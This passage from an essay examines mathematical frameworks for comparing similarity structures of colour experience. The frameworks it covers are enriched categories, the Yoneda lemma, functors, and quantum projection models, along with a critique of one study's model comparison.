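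Small asymmetries can still get lost in the total. If p = 2 and the matching is fixed, the sum of squared differences splits exactly into a part from the averages and a part from the asymmetries. For example, if one system rates a pair 6 in one direction and 4 in the other, and another system rates it 8 in both, the squared differences add up to 20. The averages account for 18 of this and the asymmetry for only 2. Researchers who want to know whether two systems share their asymmetries should report the asymmetry part separately.

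Finding the best matching is a hard optimisation problem, but Chowdhury and Mémoli point out that an existing algorithm for symmetric tables also works for asymmetric ones. *Gromov-Wasserstein Averaging in a Riemannian Framework* (2019) derives a gradient for the asymmetric case and uses it to average several networks. Both works test their methods on other data, such as migration between countries and the outlines of shapes, so it is an open question how well the methods would work on noisy similarity ratings.

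### From similarities to an enriched category

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes objects by the arrows between them. An arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to Z must combine into an arrow from X to Z, and when a chain of arrows is combined, the way they are grouped must not change the result. Every object also needs an arrow to itself that changes nothing when combined with another arrow.

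Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021), in *A relational approach to consciousness*, propose treating experiences as the objects of a category. In their simplest example, the objects are the reds of a sunset, a crayon and wine, and an arrow joins any two that are nearly indistinguishable in colour. But yes-or-no similarity may not compose. Le (2025), in *Enriched Categories Applied to Qualia Spaces*, a talk assessing the approach, gives the example of calling two colours similar if their similarity rating is above 0.5. Green can then be similar to turquoise, and turquoise to blue, without green being similar to blue.

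Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Steven Phillips and Hayato Saigo's solution, which Le examines, is to replace the arrows between experiences with numbers. This produces an enriched category. For dissimilarities, the construction works like this:

1. The possible values are the numbers from 0 upwards. There is an arrow from one number to another if the first is at least as large as the second.
2. Two values combine by addition.
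3. Composition requires an arrow from d(X,Y) + d(Y,Z) to d(X,Z), which means that d(X,Z) ≤ d(X,Y) + d(Y,Z).
4. The arrow from an object to itself requires an arrow from 0 to d(X,X), which means that d(X,X) = 0.

*Metric spaces, generalized logic, and closed categories* (Lawvere, 1973) treats a space of distances as an enriched category, in which the triangle inequality must hold. *Interleaving and Gromov-Hausdorff distance* (2017) explains that such a space does not have to be symmetric, and that two different objects can be 0 apart. Red can therefore be 6 from pink while pink is 4 from red. But the ratings for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia still violate the triangle inequality, because Jamaica and Russia are 9 apart while the two distances through Cuba, 2 and 3, add up to only 5.

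Lee-Youngzie and colleagues write that the arrows of a category accommodate violations of the triangle inequality as well as symmetry. That is true of a diagram of arrows with no composition rule and of some other relations, but not of a category that combines dissimilarities by addition. One such relation, which they mention, is being no more similar to a reference than another item is. If orange is no more similar to red than pink is, and pink is no more similar to red than crimson is, then orange is no more similar to red than crimson is. This relation always composes, but it requires a separate category for each reference and records only the order of similarities.

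As before, adding a large enough constant removes all the violations, even if the table is asymmetric. Without the constant, the table for 93 colours would have to satisfy 778,596 inequalities, one for each route from one colour to another through a third. FQXi's *Precision phenomenology*, the summary of a grant to Tsuchiya, Saigo and Phillips, gives the project's first task as testing whether colour experiences meet the conditions.

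### Other ways to compose

Le suggests a family of rules called t-norms, which combine two values between 0 and 1, as an alternative to addition. Researchers could apply these rules to similarities. If the similarity of Jamaica to Cuba is 0.8 and that of Cuba to Russia is 0.7, each rule would set a different minimum for the similarity of Jamaica to Russia.

| Rule for combining 0.8 and 0.7 | Lowest allowed similarity of Jamaica to Russia |
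|---|---|
| Take the smaller | 0.70 |
| Multiply | 0.56 |
| Add, then subtract 1 (with a minimum of 0) | 0.50 |
| "Drastic" rule: 0 unless one of the values is 1 | 0 |

Multiplying gives the multiplicative triangle inequality. Taking the smaller value gives a directed version of a strict hierarchy. The drastic rule allows any similarity between Jamaica and Russia, and every table passes it if each item's similarity to itself is 1 and all other similarities are lower. Saying that colour experiences form an enriched category is therefore informative only if researchers choose the rule before they look at the ratings and have a reason for their choice.

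### What the Yoneda lemma establishes

Tsuchiya and Saigo use categories mainly because of the Yoneda lemma, a theorem that lets mathematicians identify an object by its relations to all the objects in its category. Two objects with the same relations are isomorphic, which means category theorists treat them as the same.

For distances, the lemma has a simple form. Here are system A's distances again, with yellow included.

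| From | To red | To pink | To yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Pink | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Yellow | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Each column is a colour's profile, the list of distances to it from every colour. The distance from one profile to another is the largest increase in any entry. From red's profile (0, 4, 9) to pink's (6, 0, 7), the largest increase is 6, the distance from red to pink. From pink's profile to red's, it is 4, the distance from pink to red. *Tight spans, Isbell completions and semi-tropical modules* (2013) states the general result that replacing points with their profiles preserves every distance. *Metric-like spaces as enriched categories* (2025) describes this as a generalisation of a classical theorem about metric spaces.

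The result depends on the triangle inequality. With the ratings for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, Cuba's profile is (2, 0, 3) and Jamaica's is (0, 2, 9). The largest increase from Cuba's profile to Jamaica's is 6, although people rated the two countries only 2 apart. In the other direction the largest increase is only 2, so the profiles also create an asymmetry that the ratings didn't have.

Le asks whether the Yoneda lemma can characterise experiences by their relations, and answers "not always". For the lemma to apply, a yes-or-no relation must hold between each experience and itself, and if it holds from A to B and from B to C, it must also hold from A to C. Some judgments also relate more than two experiences, such as the judgment that red is more like orange than like blue. Le leaves the extension to such relations as an open question.

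Adding the missing arrows turns any relation into a category, but Le notes that different relations can then produce the same category. With dissimilarities, this means replacing each one with the length of the shortest path, which puts Jamaica and Russia 5 apart whether people rated them 6, 9 or 20.

Even if colour experiences met all the conditions, the lemma would not show that an experience is nothing more than its relations. The shortest travel times between cities meet the same conditions, and they too can depend on direction. If no two cities are 0 minutes apart, each has a unique profile of travel times, but a city is more than its travel times. A profile also lists the other items by name, so it doesn't establish which experience in another person corresponds to red. Tsuchiya and Saigo call their categories toy examples, and describe a full justification for defining consciousness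 by relations as something they hope to reach eventually.

### When two enriched categories match

To compare two people, researchers need a functor, a map between categories that preserves their arrows. *Probabilistic Metric Spaces as enriched categories* (2012) explains that, for distances, the functors are the maps that never increase a distance. This condition is very weak, since even a map that sends every colour to a single shade of grey satisfies it by shrinking all the distances to 0.

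Lee-Youngzie and colleagues propose relating structures of experience to other structures through structure-preserving maps, such as functors. A functor alone could match a person's whole colour space to a system with only one colour. A stricter match also requires a second functor that reverses the first. Neither functor can increase a distance, so every directed distance must be the same in both systems. This match is an isometry that keeps direction, and it distinguishes A from B. Tsuchiya and Saigo favour a slightly looser standard, categorical equivalence, which for distances also allows merging items that are 0 apart in both directions.

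Researchers also have to agree on the direction in which they record distances. *Tight spans, Isbell completions and semi-tropical modules* defines the opposite of a space as the same points with the direction of every distance reversed. If one laboratory recorded distances from subject to referent and another from referent to subject, the same judgments would give opposite spaces, which could seem not to match.

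Le offers the enriched quiver as an alternative that doesn't require composition. It is a table with a value for every ordered pair, and each question, such as how cold or how angry one colour seems compared with another, has its own table. Each table is close to a directed network, so Chowdhury and Mémoli's distance could compare two people's tables. But without composition, the Yoneda lemma no longer applies.

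### Similarity as successive projection

In Pothos, Busemeyer and Trueblood (2013), in *A quantum geometric model of similarity*, similarity follows the mathematics of quantum probability. The researchers assume nothing about quantum physics in the brain. They represent what a person is thinking as an arrow of length 1, written ψ, and each concept as a line, a plane or a larger subspace. Projecting the arrow onto a subspace means dropping it perpendicularly onto the subspace, like a shadow. To compare a with b, the person projects the thought onto a and then projects the result onto b:

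S(a,b) = ‖P_b P_a ψ‖²

Here P_a and P_b are the two projections, and the similarity is the squared length of the vector left after applying both. Applying them in a different order can change that length, so the similarity of a to b can differ from the similarity of b to a.

Pothos and colleagues explain Tversky's result for countries by giving China a larger subspace than North Korea, because people know more about China. In a simple example, China's subspace is the floor of a room and North Korea's is a line rising from it at 45 degrees. The initial thought is a vector that is neutral between the two, so projecting it onto either one keeps the same share of its squared length, here ⅔.

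- **North Korea to China:** The line keeps ⅔. Projecting from the line to the floor keeps half of that, so the similarity is ⅓.
- **China to North Korea:** The floor keeps ⅔. In this example, the projected thought then lies at 60 degrees to the line, so projecting it onto the line keeps only a quarter, and the similarity is ⅙.

The model also handles context by passing the thought through the other options before comparing a country with Austria. If Hungary and Poland are 20 degrees apart, going from one to the other keeps 88 per cent of the squared length, whereas at 60 degrees it would keep only 25 per cent. Sweden's similarity to Austria is therefore higher when the other two options are close together. Pothos and colleagues leave out violations of minimality, which they attribute to noise.

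These are elegant explanations, but of effects that later studies have struggled to reproduce.

### Angles and the triangle inequality

The quantum model can also violate the multiplicative triangle inequality. Suppose three items are lines in a plane, with 45 degrees between neighbours and 90 degrees between the outer two. If the thought starts on the line of the first item in each comparison, the similarity of two items is the squared cosine of the angle between them. Each neighbouring pair then has a similarity of 0.5 and the outer pair has a similarity of 0, but the inequality requires the outer pair's similarity to be at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

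The angles still obey the triangle inequality, since 45 + 45 = 90. With single lines and this starting point, the model keeps a metric but replaces Shepard's exponential curve with a squared cosine. Two similarities of 0.8 correspond to angles of about 26.6 degrees, so the third angle can't exceed 53.1 degrees and the third similarity must be at least 0.36. The multiplicative inequality would require at least 0.64. A rating of 0.1 for Jamaica and Russia would fall below both limits, and to fit it the model would need larger subspaces or a different starting thought.

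Pothos and colleagues designed the model to explain judgments, not to decide whether two minds have the same structure. Two systems might count as having the same structure if a single rotation or reflection carries every subspace in one onto its partner in the other. If the subspaces are single lines, this mapping would preserve the angles between them, so it would be another isometry. To match asymmetries as well, the two systems would need corresponding starting thoughts.

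### Colours as single lines

Epping and colleagues represent each colour by a single line because people don't know more about one colour than another. The similarity is then

S(a,b) = cos²(angle from ψ to a) × cos²(angle from a to b)

The second factor is the same in both orders, so any asymmetry must come from the starting thought. Suppose red and pink are 45 degrees apart and a thought starts 15 degrees from red and 30 degrees from pink. The similarity is 0.93 × 0.5 = 0.47 for red followed by pink, and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.38 for pink followed by red.

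The researchers tried three influences on the starting thought: the relative weight of the first and second colours, what remained from the previous comparison, and the salience of each colour. They built the colour spaces from the ratings of ten other people, then fitted the models to each participant. They compared the models by BIC, a score that rises with a model's error and, here, by about 5.8 points for each extra parameter, so lower is better. The table shows the results for three-dimensional spaces.

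| Model | Added parameters | Squared error | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum, nothing added | 0 | 1,520.9 | 501.0 |
| Quantum, salience | 0 | 1,267.9 | 442.1 |
| Quantum, previous comparison | 1 | 1,354.5 | 469.2 |
| Quantum, weight of first and second colour | 1 | 658.6 | 235.6 |
| Quantum, weight and salience | 1 | 659.4 | 236.0 |
| Quantum, weight and previous comparison | 2 | 650.9 | 237.6 |
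| Scaling, nothing added | 0 | 767.5 | 279.4 |
| Scaling, direction | 1 | 744.3 | 275.3 |
| Scaling, a bias for each colour | 9 | 600.7 | 252.0 |

The best quantum model beats the best scaling model by 16.4 points, but by only 4 in two dimensions (260.6 against 264.6). Epping and colleagues favour the quantum approach. Without any additions, however, the scaling model does much better, so the result depends on the one parameter that weights the first and second colours.

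That parameter cannot produce an asymmetry. In the paper's formula, it applies to positions in the sequence, not to particular colours. Suppose all the weight is on the second colour. For red followed by pink, the thought starts on pink, moves to red and returns to pink. For pink followed by red, it starts on red, moves to pink and returns to red. Both routes cross the same angle twice, so with 45 degrees between the colours the similarity is 0.25 in either order. The similarity is also the same in both orders for any other division of the weight. Salience and the previous comparison can make the orders differ, but adding either to the winning model did not improve its BIC.

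The winning model therefore fits the ratings better for some reason other than asymmetry. The weight also changes how steeply similarity falls as the angle grows, from the cosine squared when all the weight is on the first colour to the cosine's fourth power when it is all on the second. This could help the model fit people who use the rating scale differently. The scaling model's direction parameter doesn't affect the steepness, so a fairer comparison would let the steepness of Shepard's curve vary from person to person.

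The poor fit of the quantum model with nothing added may also be partly an artefact of how it combines colours. In the two-dimensional space, the arrows for blue and light blue point in nearly opposite directions. This makes the colours very similar, because similarity depends only on the line each arrow lies along. But adding the two arrows in equal parts nearly cancels them out, and the small remainder is almost perpendicular to both, which would make blue and light blue very different in the model. Putting most of the weight on one colour avoids this problem, and most participants' best-fitting weights were close to one extreme or the other.

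### Were the parameters chosen in advance?

Epping and colleagues took the three influences from earlier research but did not fix the strength of each in advance. They let the weight of the two colours vary because earlier work gave no way to predict whether the first or the second would matter more. They designed the salience measures to reproduce the direction of the asymmetries they had already found. They describe the model's triangle violations as a priori predictions because they changed nothing after fitting the model, but those predictions use weights fitted to the same ratings.

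They hope future work will constrain the parameters enough to predict individual judgments. A first test could use their own data, fitting the weight to half of the colour pairs and predicting the ratings of the other half. Testing the quantum account of asymmetry would also require a rule, fixed in advance, for which colour the starting thought favours.

Tsuchiya and colleagues extend the quantum approach from judgments to experience, again without relying on quantum physics in the brain. They treat experiences as quantities that a measurement can change, and sensory input and attention as the state that sets the probability of each result. They leave the detailed mathematics to future work. On this view, two systems could be compared only in corresponding states, so anyone matching a person with a machine would first have to decide what in the machine corresponds to attention.
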